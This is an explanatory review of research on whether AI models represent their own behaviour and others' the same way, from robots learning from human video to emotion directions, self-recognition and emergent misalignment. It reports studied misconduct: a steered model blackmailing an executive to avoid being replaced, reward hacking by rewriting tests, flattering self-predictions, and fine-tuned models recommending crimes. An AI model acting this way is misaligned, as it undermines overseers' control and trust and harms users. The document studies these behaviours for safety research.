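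*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot could learn from recordings of people. The team recorded 14 hours of people doing household tasks while wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist. They then trained a model that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Half the training data came from these recordings and half from robots doing related tasks. In each test, the robot had to handle something that appeared only in the human data.

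| Task | What only the human data showed | Score with robot data only | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The most striking case is sorting eggs by colour. The robot data covered putting eggs into cartons but not sorting them, so a model trained only on that data placed the colours roughly at random. After training on the human data as well, the robot sorted most of the eggs correctly.

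The benefit depended on how varied the model's earlier robot training was. Kareer and colleagues varied this across models when they repeated the experiment. Models with no earlier robot training, or with a quarter of the full variety, gained nothing from the human data. Models with three-quarters or more gained a good deal, and gained most when the earlier training also included other kinds of robot.

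The models' internal activity changed in a similar way. Without earlier robot training, activity for human and robot data formed separate clusters. The clusters increasingly overlapped as training became more varied. Kareer and colleagues conclude that varied training produces representations that don't depend on whose body is moving, and that these make the transfer possible. This is evidence that learning can favour a shared code but doesn't guarantee one, since the model with no earlier robot training learned from both kinds of data in a single network and still represented them separately.

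The overlap is only suggestive, because it comes from a two-dimensional map made with a method that can distort distances. Cross-decoding would be a better test, and intervening on the shared activity would be better still.

Kareer and colleagues emphasise that they used no explicit method to align the human and robot data. The training loss included no such method, but they had already solved part of the correspondence problem manually. They tracked 17 points on each human hand, used the palm and two of the fingers to define something like the end of a robot arm, and expressed its movements in the format they used for robots. They couldn't reliably measure how far a person's hand was open, so the model learned to use its gripper from robot data alone. The head camera also showed each task from the point of view of the person doing it, which is much easier to learn from than a view of someone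 else across the room.

### Why sharing speeds learning and causes interference

A system with separate codes for watching and doing has to learn everything twice. If it learns by watching that brown eggs go in the left carton, it has to learn that again for its own movements, whereas a system with a shared code has to learn it only once.

The disadvantage appears when a system has to use the code for two things at once. Pickering and Garrod mention ballroom dancers, who each have to predict that one partner will step forward while the other steps back. The earlier toy system without the swap, where performing an action adds 2 to the third coordinate, could represent two simultaneous events by adding their activity.

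| What is happening | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It watches a lift while performing a twist | (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |
| It watches a twist while performing a lift | (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |

The results are identical, so the system can't determine who is lifting and who is twisting. The self-tag doesn't help, because it shows only that the system is doing something. Adding two units so that watching and doing each had their own pair would remove the confusion, but the system would have to learn everything twice.

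Sebastian Musslick and colleagues have studied this trade-off in artificial neural networks. Networks that share representations between tasks learn the tasks faster but are worse at performing them at the same time. We should therefore expect more sharing in systems that alternate between watching and acting than in those that have to do both at once. A language model largely avoids this problem because it keeps separate activations for each piece of text, so it doesn't have to add its representation of what a user wrote to its representation of what it is writing.

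Sharing can also do harm during training, if learning from one source disturbs what a system has learned from another. Kareer and colleagues found a possible example in the task where the robot tidied the dresser. Adding human data did not help models with half the variety of earlier training or less, and may have made them perform worse. But these models' representations overlapped least, so a shared code does not obviously explain the result.

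### Mirror neurons in a small network?

Wyrick's (2025) master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, reports that small networks can develop something like mirror neurons and suggests that these could help make AI systems cooperative. The networks learned a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, cross rough ground and lose energy. A character that runs out is stuck until it catches a fly or gets help. Each network received 100 numbers describing the state of the game and learned from labelled examples whether Frog should hop, jump, leap or help.

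Wyrick looked for neurons that became more active both when Frog was in distress and when Toad was, and gave each neuron a score:

score = the smaller of (rise when Frog is in distress) and (rise when Toad is in distress)

In one network with two hidden layers of 17 neurons, four neurons in the first layer stood out. One of these four had an average activity of 0.003 when neither Frog nor Toad was in distress, 0.054 when only Frog was, 0.039 when only Toad was, and 0.129 when both were.

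The input format can explain this pattern. The game marks distress with the number 9 for both Frog and Toad, so a neuron that responds to nines will be active when either character is in distress and more active when both are. Because Wyrick had given both characters' distress the same symbol, the network didn't have to learn that Toad's distress is like Frog's.

Distress is also a state, not an action, and the network never had to predict what Toad would do. The result is therefore co-activation in response to a shared input, which is much weaker than a match between observing a behaviour and performing it.

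Wyrick traced the connections from these neurons and found that the clearest route led to leaping, which gets Frog away from rough ground. One route to helping relied on neurons that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's, though another used both kinds of neuron. The average score across neurons peaked early in training, then fell as the network kept improving. If the pattern were essential to playing well, it should have strengthened as the network got better.

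### When the prediction is the act

Language gives a model common symbols on a much larger scale, because people use the same words for a lie whoever tells it. A language model also uses those symbols for its output. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To make the model write, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To make DeepMind's network act, an engineer had to supply an agent for it to control, but a language model needs only this loop, because sampling from its prediction is itself the act.

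Knowledge and capacity are therefore unusually close in language models. A model that can accurately predict how a fraudulent invoice continues can also write one, unless post-training or something else prevents it. But this applies only to behaviour that consists of producing text, and getting the invoice paid requires access to other systems.

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, asks whether either understanding or production can fail in such a model while the other still works, as can happen in people with brain damage. Some of them can write but not read, and others have the reverse problem. A model with the equivalent of the first condition would produce the right word but fail to recognise it as right.

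Saldaña Ulloa tests recognition by checking whether the model gives the right word a higher probability than a particular rival. He tests production by checking whether the model writes the right word under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If the right word has a probability of 0.4 and the rival 0.3, the other words share the remaining 0.3, so none of them can beat 0.4 and the model passes both tests.

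Suppose the right word has a probability of 0.3, the rival 0.2 and a third word 0.5. The model still succeeds at recognition, because it ranks the right word above the rival, but it fails at production because it writes the third word.

A model that writes the right word must also recognise it, because it can write the word only by giving it a higher probability than every other word, including the rival. No experiment could overturn this result, which Saldaña Ulloa calls a theorem.

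However, the theorem fails if the program samples at random instead of always picking the most probable token. A model that gave the right word a probability of 0.3 and the rival 0.5 would still write the right word three times in ten. The theorem can also fail for words made of several tokens. Suppose the right word's two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the rival's have 0.4 and 0.9. If 0.5 is the highest probability at the first step and 0.4 is the highest at the second, picking the most probable token each time produces the right word. But the right word's total probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the rival's is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the model ranks the rival higher.

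Recognition here also means only ranking one word above another. The theorem follows from computing both scores from the same list of probabilities, so it would hold whatever the model did internally to produce that list.

### The codes at the two ends

Saldaña Ulloa also examined the two tables that connect words to the models' internal activity. The input table turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output table turns the model's final activity into a probability for each token. Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both purposes because their designers chose to. In the Pythia models, a family of small open models, the two tables can differ.

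His index of similarity runs from 0, for two unrelated random tables, to 1, for identical ones. The six Pythia models he tested scored between 0.23 and 0.35, so learning had made the tables much more alike than chance would, but far from identical. Even these scores leave out some differences, because the index's components ignore any that rotating one table would remove. Without such a rotation, a decoder fitted to one table might do badly on the other.

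In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, one measure of the similarity between the input and output tables rose from 0.02 at the start of training to 0.49 after 4,000 steps, then fell to 0.21 by the end. The output table had moved about three times as far from its starting point as the input table. If prediction pushed a model steadily towards one code, we would expect the similarity to keep rising or level off.

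The tables are only the first and last steps, though, and they encode tokens, not behaviours. A model's representation of fraud is more likely to be in the layers between them, which the index doesn't cover.

### The tests that failed

Saldaña Ulloa had planned to support the index with behavioural evidence, but withdrew those tests after finding they couldn't separate recognition from production. In the first, he counted how often models passed the test of one ability but failed the test of the other. As the theorem implies, one of the four possible outcomes could almost never occur. The models also got every item right in one recognition set and every item wrong in one production set, so the counts couldn't show any relation between the two abilities.

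He then tried the equivalent of a lesion study, in which he disabled one component of a model at a time and measured the damage to each ability. The damage to recognition and the damage to production tended to go together, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.48. This looked like evidence of a common mechanism, but the two scores had a term in common:

recognition = a − b

production = a − c

The terms a, b and c are the logarithms of the probabilities of the right word, the rival and the model's top choice. Suppose disabling a component lowers a by 2 and leaves b and c unchanged. Both scores then fall by 2, even if the component has no special role in either ability. Changes in a accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in damage to production and 57 per cent of the variation in damage to recognition. When Saldaña Ulloa removed the shared term, a, the correlation fell to 0.13, barely distinguishable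 from chance.

He also looked for components whose removal damaged one ability much more than the other. His first three measures mostly reflected overall damage to the model. A fourth measure, based on ranks, avoided this problem but could almost never have identified a component as unusual.

Saldaña Ulloa concludes that no pair of scores taken from the output can isolate recognition from production. That is a good reason not to claim either that the two dissociate in these models or that they don't. Yet he states in his discussion that the models show no dissociation in their behaviour, a claim the withdrawn tests can't support.

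### One output, two codes

It is tempting to argue that because a language model has one output, it must have one code for everyone's behaviour. But a model could contain two separate networks, A and B, and combine their predictions like this:

P(next token) = s × A(text) + (1 − s) × B(text)

The switch s is 1 when the assistant is speaking and 0 when anyone else is. Network A would learn to predict the assistant, and network B would learn to predict users and characters in stories. From outside, the whole system would look like any other language model, with one list of probabilities and one loss. But a decoder fitted to A's activity might fail completely on B's, and changing B's representation of a lie would not change what the assistant wrote. Designers could also encourage such a split by changing the training loss.

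Such a model would be wasteful, because both networks would have to learn grammar, arithmetic and how people behave when angry. Ordinary training would probably produce a more efficient model, in which the two networks share whatever they both need. Sharing avoids the most duplication for general knowledge of this kind, and the least for anything only one network uses, such as the particular way an assistant turns down a request.

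## Do language models represent their own behaviour and that of others in the same way?

A language model could in principle use one network to predict the assistant and another to predict everyone else, so we need experiments to find out what real models do. But a model's "own behaviour" can mean several things. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a story in which a con man writes to a widow. The con man's letter appears in the assistant's turn of the conversation, so its assigned role is assistant. The model is also the letter's actual author, because it generated the words, but the character telling the lies is the con man.

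A developer can separate role from authorship by pasting another model's reply into the assistant's turn. The model then continues a message that the conversation wrongly labels as its own. Four studies from 2026 varied combinations of role, authorship and character, and they differed in how much they found models use the same representations for their own behaviour and that of others.

### Emotions learned from stories

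Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions that stand for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character feels the emotion but the text never names it. They then recorded the model's activity on these stories and calculated

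direction for an emotion = average activity in stories about it − average activity across all emotions

They also removed the main patterns of variation that appear in emotionally neutral text.

The resulting directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Activity along the "terrified" direction was higher when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the two messages differed by only one digit.

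The directions came from stories about characters, but they also affect what the assistant chooses. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

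They also tried steering in a blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an assistant that reads a company's emails. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The table shows how often the model blackmailed Kyle when the researchers added or subtracted a direction scaled to 5 per cent of the typical size of the model's activity.

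| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

These rates come from an earlier version of the model. The final version never blackmailed anyone in the scenario because it was so likely to notice that it was being tested.

This is good evidence for a shared cause, because a representation taken from text about other characters changed what the assistant did. But the shared representation is of desperation, not blackmail. The neurons for fighting in mice raised the same issue, since they may represent how aggressive a situation is without representing how to attack.

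The effects were still fairly specific. A push towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a negative mood isn't enough to cause it. A strong push towards "angry" led the assistant to tell the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten Kyle with.

Steering shows that amplifying a direction can change behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much the direction contributes without amplification. Sofroniew and colleagues found more activity along the "desperate" direction in versions of the scenario that produced more blackmail, but they compared only six versions. They also note that many other representations probably contribute to such a complex behaviour.

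### The person speaking and the person listening

In a conversation, the model has to track both participants' emotions at once. To see how it does this, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each participant's emotion at random. For each participant's turns, they found one set of directions for the human's emotions and another for the assistant's.

The direction for the assistant's fear during its own turn was very similar to the direction for the user's fear during the user's turn. The two directions for the fear of whoever was not speaking were also very similar to each other. But the directions for the current speaker's fear were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's fear.

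The two sets nevertheless had the same internal geometry. For example, the present speaker's fear might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and their anxiety (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), while the other speaker's fear is (0, 0, 1, 0) and their anxiety (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). Fear and anxiety have a cosine of 0.8 within each set, but the two vectors for fear have a cosine of 0. A decoder trained to read the present speaker's fear would therefore not detect the other speaker's.

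Matching geometry is stronger evidence here than in the monkey experiment with four objects, because the researchers compared the similarities among 171 emotions directly, without first fitting a transformation to make the two sets agree.

Separate directions also avoid the confusion that arose in the toy system that watched and acted at once. A model writing a calm reply to a frightened user may need to represent both emotions at the same point in the text and keep track of which emotion belongs to whom.

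Neither set of directions is specific to the assistant. The researchers found much the same directions when they replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore seems to use the same code for desperation when it reads a desperate user's message and when it writes a desperate reply. This is a shared code in the sense used for brains, although the researchers can't rule out that they missed an additional representation specific to the assistant.

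### A tag on the model's own messages

Li and colleagues, who described a representation as content plus an offset for the model's own messages, varied only the role assigned to each text. They took short, neutral descriptions that the models had not written and presented each as a message from the assistant, the user, or the system, where developers usually put instructions.

The offset works like the self-tag in the toy system. A later step can use it to identify the source of the text, or ignore it and answer a question about the text regardless of who sent it.

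To find out which models carry such a tag, they measured the distances between the three versions of each text. They counted a layer as carrying the tag if the assistant's version was the odd one out in at least 80 per cent of 75 test texts. The 13 models mentioned earlier each had at least one such layer after the first third of the network.

The researchers then asked each model who had written the message. Seven models recognised their own messages, meaning they answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for messages in the assistant's role than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B gave this answer with a probability of 77 per cent for its own messages and at most 7 per cent for the rest. Recognition was much weaker in some of the others. Before the researchers edited EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, it answered "you" for 24 per cent of its own messages and 5 per cent of the user's.

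All seven were among the 13 models with the tag. If recognition had nothing to do with the tag, the probability of this would be the number of ways to choose 7 models from the 13, divided by the number of ways to choose 7 from all 25:

1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

This calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the models as independent, when several come from the same developers and may have had similar training.

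The edits described earlier are more convincing. They removed recognition in all seven configurations, which covered six of the seven models, one of them in two modes. The researchers also made the reverse edit, giving a user's message the values that mark the model's own. Every configuration then classified the user's message as its own more often. The edit closed only 9 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of message in GLM-5.3-Flash, but more than half in most of the others.

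A number-guessing game tested whether the tag affects behaviour when nobody asks about authorship. One message announces that its writer has chosen a secret number. The model should invite the user to guess if the model wrote the message, and should guess if the user wrote it. Removing the tag made gpt-oss-120b switch from setter to guesser in every game. Across the nine testable combinations of configuration and instructions, the edits never moved the model's role in the wrong direction. In five of them, though, one of the two edits had no effect, so the models may also have had other ways to work out whose turn it was.

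Part of the tag can depend on formatting. The standard template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning section to the model's earlier replies. When the researchers left this section out, the model's probability of claiming its own messages fell from 79 to 10 per cent. It still claimed 63 per cent of them when it could reason before answering. The gpt-oss models kept most of their ability to recognise their own messages when the researchers hid the equivalent formatting.

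The equation also doesn't prove that the content is the same in both roles. In Qwen3.8-27B, the offset for a new text had an average cosine similarity above 0.76 with the typical offset, which suggests that the model adds a similar tag to every text. But the toy system whose first two coordinates swap during action would score 0.82 on this measure, because its tag is large compared with the swap.

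The models could report the last number in a message equally well in any role, which is stronger evidence for shared content. But the messages were neutral descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model represents a lie by the assistant in the same way as a lie by the user.

### Recognising text the model wrote

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, varied actual authorship. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next token as it reads a text, using the entropy of its predictions:

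H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every possible next token, and p is the probability the model gives to each. Entropy is low when the model gives most of the probability to one token. It is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01.

Five models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all the answers as if they were its own replies. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model's text were just more predictable, all five should have had the lowest entropy on that model's answers.

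The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters but reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. It also depended on training. The researchers compared versions of OLMo-3 32B from successive training stages, giving each version text it had generated and text by other models.

| Stage of training | Entropy on its own text, in the assistant's turn | Entropy on its own text, elsewhere |
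|---|---|---|
| Base model, after pretraining | About the same as on other text | About the same as on other text |
| After imitating example replies | Lower | Higher |
| After learning which of two replies people prefer | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, by a wider margin |

Pretraining alone didn't make this model treat its own text differently. The difference appeared when developers trained it to imitate replies, even though it hadn't written them. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's turns makes the model more confident on those turns, and that this confidence reinforces itself.

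They traced part of the process to surprise, which measures how unlikely the model thought the latest token was:

S = −log p(the token that appeared)

In both the base and post-trained models, entropy tended to rise after a token that was more surprising than expected and to fall after one that was less surprising. But at the start of an assistant's reply, the post-trained model's entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Since a model's own text is usually unsurprising to it, part of the effect may not require the model to recognise an author.

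In the same study, the researchers conclude that many of the representations they could decode have no causal role. They found patterns of activity that corresponded to entropy and to surprise, and tried steering with both. Steering the model across an entropy range of 0.93 changed its actual entropy by only 0.04 in conversations and 0.06 on web text. Steering it towards higher surprise raised its entropy by about as much as the change in surprise. This success makes the null result for entropy more informative than the one from the gambling experiment, though the comparison between surprise and entropy isn't exact, because the researchers steered surprise across 40 layers and entropy across only 17.

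At least for its own uncertainty, the model also used different representations for text it wrote and text it only read. The researchers kept the model and the conversation format the same but replaced the assistant's replies with another model's. The patterns for entropy and surprise then lay in directions nearly perpendicular to those for the model's own replies.

Post-trained models can also report whether someone else wrote the start of their reply, but they seem to do this differently. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and describe it, then to judge whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. After the model had chosen a food and answered, they replaced its stored activity for the question with activity from a request to describe haggis. The model then wrongly reported that someone else had started its answer. Equivalent replacements had the same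 effect in all eight topics they tried.

This suggests the model compares its reply with an intention stored when it read the question. The part of the change along the entropy and surprise patterns had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore be more confident on its own text without using that confidence to judge who wrote it.

A model that recognises its own text may still not know how it behaves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. A model's behaviour correlated more strongly with its predictions about capable AI agents in general (0.28) and with other models'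 predictions about themselves (0.35).

A model's account of itself therefore seems to draw mostly on general knowledge of AI systems. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, with models giving lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. But these findings come from answers to questions, and the representations that produce a behaviour may differ from those a model uses to describe it.

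### What the assistant shares with its characters

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) varied the character while the model remained the author. Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, answered emotional messages as the ordinary assistant or as one of four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. In another condition, it wrote stories about other characters.

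To compare the conditions, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe a model's activity with a large dictionary of features:

activity ≈ a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + …

Training keeps most of the coefficients at zero, so only a few features describe any one moment, and researchers can often work out what each feature responds to. Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a condition if its average activity there was at least half its average in the condition where it was most active. The table shows how many features each pair of conditions shared.

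| Layer | Features compared | Assistant and personas | Personas and stories | Assistant and stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 101 | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| 17 | 206 | 44 | 14 | 7 |
| 22 | 188 | 24 | 7 | 4 |

They conclude that a persona keeps a core of the assistant's features and adds others, while a story character lacks that core. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples from the assistant and from every persona, including the dog. Another, related to being an artificial system, was active in 47 to 99 per cent of samples, depending on the persona.

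Danilov and colleagues were looking for differences between conditions, so they discarded features that were active about equally often in all of them. If the model used one feature for fear whoever was afraid, this filter would have removed it before they counted the overlap. The table therefore shows how the features that distinguish the conditions are distributed, not how much the assistant and story characters share overall. The small overlap between the assistant and the stories need not contradict the emotion experiments, in which directions from stories changed the assistant's choices.

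The conditions also differ in more than the character, because a persona replies to a user and a character in a story usually doesn't. A feature for comforting the user may be absent in a story simply because there is no user to comfort. Testing a persona and a story character with the same name, job and lines would separate these explanations better.

The researchers also found two features that affect whether the model speaks as a character or describes one from outside. Both were active in nearly all stories written on request and in most persona replies, but in less than 8 per cent of the assistant's replies. When the researchers suppressed them, the model tended to stop speaking as the character and explain how it would play the part. One of the features was sometimes active in the assistant's ordinary replies, most often when users expressed stress (23 per cent of samples) or anger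 (16 per cent). The assistant might then become theatrical.

The main findings also held in Llama-3.1-8B. However, the researchers relied partly on another language model to judge what steering with each feature did. In a check against human labels, about a tenth of the effects it reported were false positives.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Amplifying a feature often fails to make a language model produce more of the kind of text that activates it. Researchers often assume that it will, and name the feature after that text. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, found that features from sparse autoencoders steered models much less effectively than a prompt telling the model what to write about.

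Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer an explanation. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make certain words more likely to come next. They scored each feature for both roles in two Gemma 2 models and found that few scored highly on both. Input features were most common in early layers and output features in late ones.

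One feature in layer 8 responds strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it a little did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as though it had just read "primary". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with an input score of zero made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Steering worked better when Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores. The table shows their results on AxBench, which gives text a combined score for containing the concept, reading well and following the user's instructions.

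| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, as Arad and colleagues measured them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Telling the model in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that is relative to AxBench's results. Relative to their own measurement of all the features, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. Each feature in the benchmark has its own concept, so discarding a feature also removes its concept from the test, and some of the gain may come from dropping concepts that were hard to steer towards.

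A language model predicts the next word of a user's message with the same layers it uses to write its own messages, so it can use the same input features and the same output features for both. The division between input and output features therefore doesn't separate the model's own behaviour from other people's, although it resembles the separate sensory and motor codes that common coding theory rejects. The division matters more for interpreting experiments, because a feature that responds to descriptions of lying may do little to make a model lie. Researchers who link a feature to emergent misalignment likewise have to show that it changes what the model does.

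Even a feature that affects the output may affect it differently in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores for possible next words changed. Few features had the same effect each time. For features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, the effects tended to vary along a few directions. Features involved in operations such as copying a word had much more scattered effects, because the result depends on which word the model is copying.

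Something similar could happen with behaviour. Suppose a feature helps the model do whatever the current character would do. Amplifying it might make a kind character kinder and a cruel one crueller, and these effects could cancel out when averaged over many characters. A researcher looking for a fixed "cruelty" direction would then miss the feature, even if the model used it for every character, including the assistant.

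## Does learning about harmful conduct make a model inclined to it?

A language model's training data could include a novel about a poisoner, which describes what somebody else did; a news article about chatbots that lie, which makes a claim about how AI systems behave; and a transcript of an assistant recommending a dangerous dose, in which the model itself gives the harmful answer. Researchers know most about transcripts, which can change a model's behaviour far beyond their subject. Claims about AI systems can also change a model's behaviour, but there is much less evidence about novels.

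### Training a model to give bad answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, with replies that had security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave broadly.

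Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice on eight topics. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in four smaller open-weight models. They trained some versions on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and others on good answers in the same fields. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. The versions trained on harmful answers gave misaligned but coherent replies between 17 and 35 per cent of the time. The highest rate among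 the versions trained on good answers was 0.42 per cent, or one reply in 240.

Eight questions are a small sample of what users might ask, and critics have called this kind of evaluation unrealistic. But both sets of versions answered the same questions, and the difference between them is too large for the choice of questions to explain. Most of the replies were still acceptable, so the "broad" misalignment was far from total.

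Marks and colleagues report a control that changes only the request, so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Training on the same replies then no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. The model practises writing insecure code in both versions of the training, so practising the harmful act isn't enough to create a general disposition to harm.

A model can also become misaligned without training on examples written by somebody else. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its own answers and not others, to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. When they rewarded wrong answers, the model became broadly misaligned. Because a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written reply, they suspect that training activates a representation of misaligned behaviour that the model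 already has.

### Characters from the pretraining text

They looked for such a representation by training a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity, which produced 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 whose activity had risen in the misaligned models, then steered with each one. Ten had especially strong control over misalignment.

The strongest feature was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Like the emotion directions taken from stories, these results are evidence of a shared cause.

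Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Someone who writes "by all means, drive home after six pints" is mocking the idea, but steering with this feature makes a model's answers to users more harmful. A representation can therefore respond to text whose writer disapproves of the conduct and still help produce that conduct.

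The features also cause different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the feature for questionable characters made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. This is evidence against the model having a single internal setting for "evil".

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. They chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link with misalignment. Steering with 25 of these made a well-behaved model misaligned but still coherent. Steering with randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature raised the misalignment rate to 62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. That feature responds to users who try to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode.

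However, a feature that can cause misalignment may not be the one that fine-tuning uses. The rise in a feature's activity during fine-tuning didn't predict how well the feature worked for steering. In two of the models, the feature that best caused misalignment didn't consistently remove it across medicine, law and security.

### Telling a model how AI systems behave

In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German," but on no examples of Pangolin's replies. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, so training on a claim about the character had changed how the model behaved as that character.

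Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether this also works for misconduct (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task, for example by rewriting the test that checks a program instead of fixing the program. They generated one set of documents claiming that Claude often does this and another claiming that it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations, and both used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so a difference in results would come from what the documents claimed, not from how often they mentioned the subject.

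In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after training on documents with the claim that Claude does it, and fell from 4.7 to 3.5 per cent after training on documents with the claim that it doesn't. In a version of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set of documents and fell from 4.1 to 2.9 per cent after the second. But one of the smaller models didn't hack more after the first set, and another didn't hack less after the second.

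Documents can also teach a model to think about something they discourage. The share of the largest model's written reasoning that was about seeking reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent after training on the documents that described Claude as a reward hacker. It also rose to 2.2 per cent after training on the other set, even though the model then cheated less. Some documents in that set argued that doing what the user wants is the best way to maximise reward.

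Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to rewrite tests, and weakened most of the others. Yet an effect that seems to have disappeared may still influence later learning. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on the documents and then on helpful replies, after which the models showed very little reward-seeking. When the researchers then rewarded cheating, the models trained on documents describing Claude as a reward hacker became much more reward-seeking than the others. Hu and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

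### Can descriptions of AI fulfil themselves?

If claims about Claude can change Claude, then stories and articles about dangerous AI on the internet might make AI systems more dangerous. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) called this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*, and tested it by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1 per cent of the training text was added documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

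Each test question described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an assistant might choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or its own. The researchers had based the added documents on some of the questions and held out the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

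| Training text | Questions used to write documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the fairer test, because a model can't do well on those questions by remembering a document about the same situation. Documents about misaligned AI made no difference there, while documents about aligned AI had a very large effect. Even the rise from 45 to 51 per cent is hard to interpret, since a model choosing at random would score 50.

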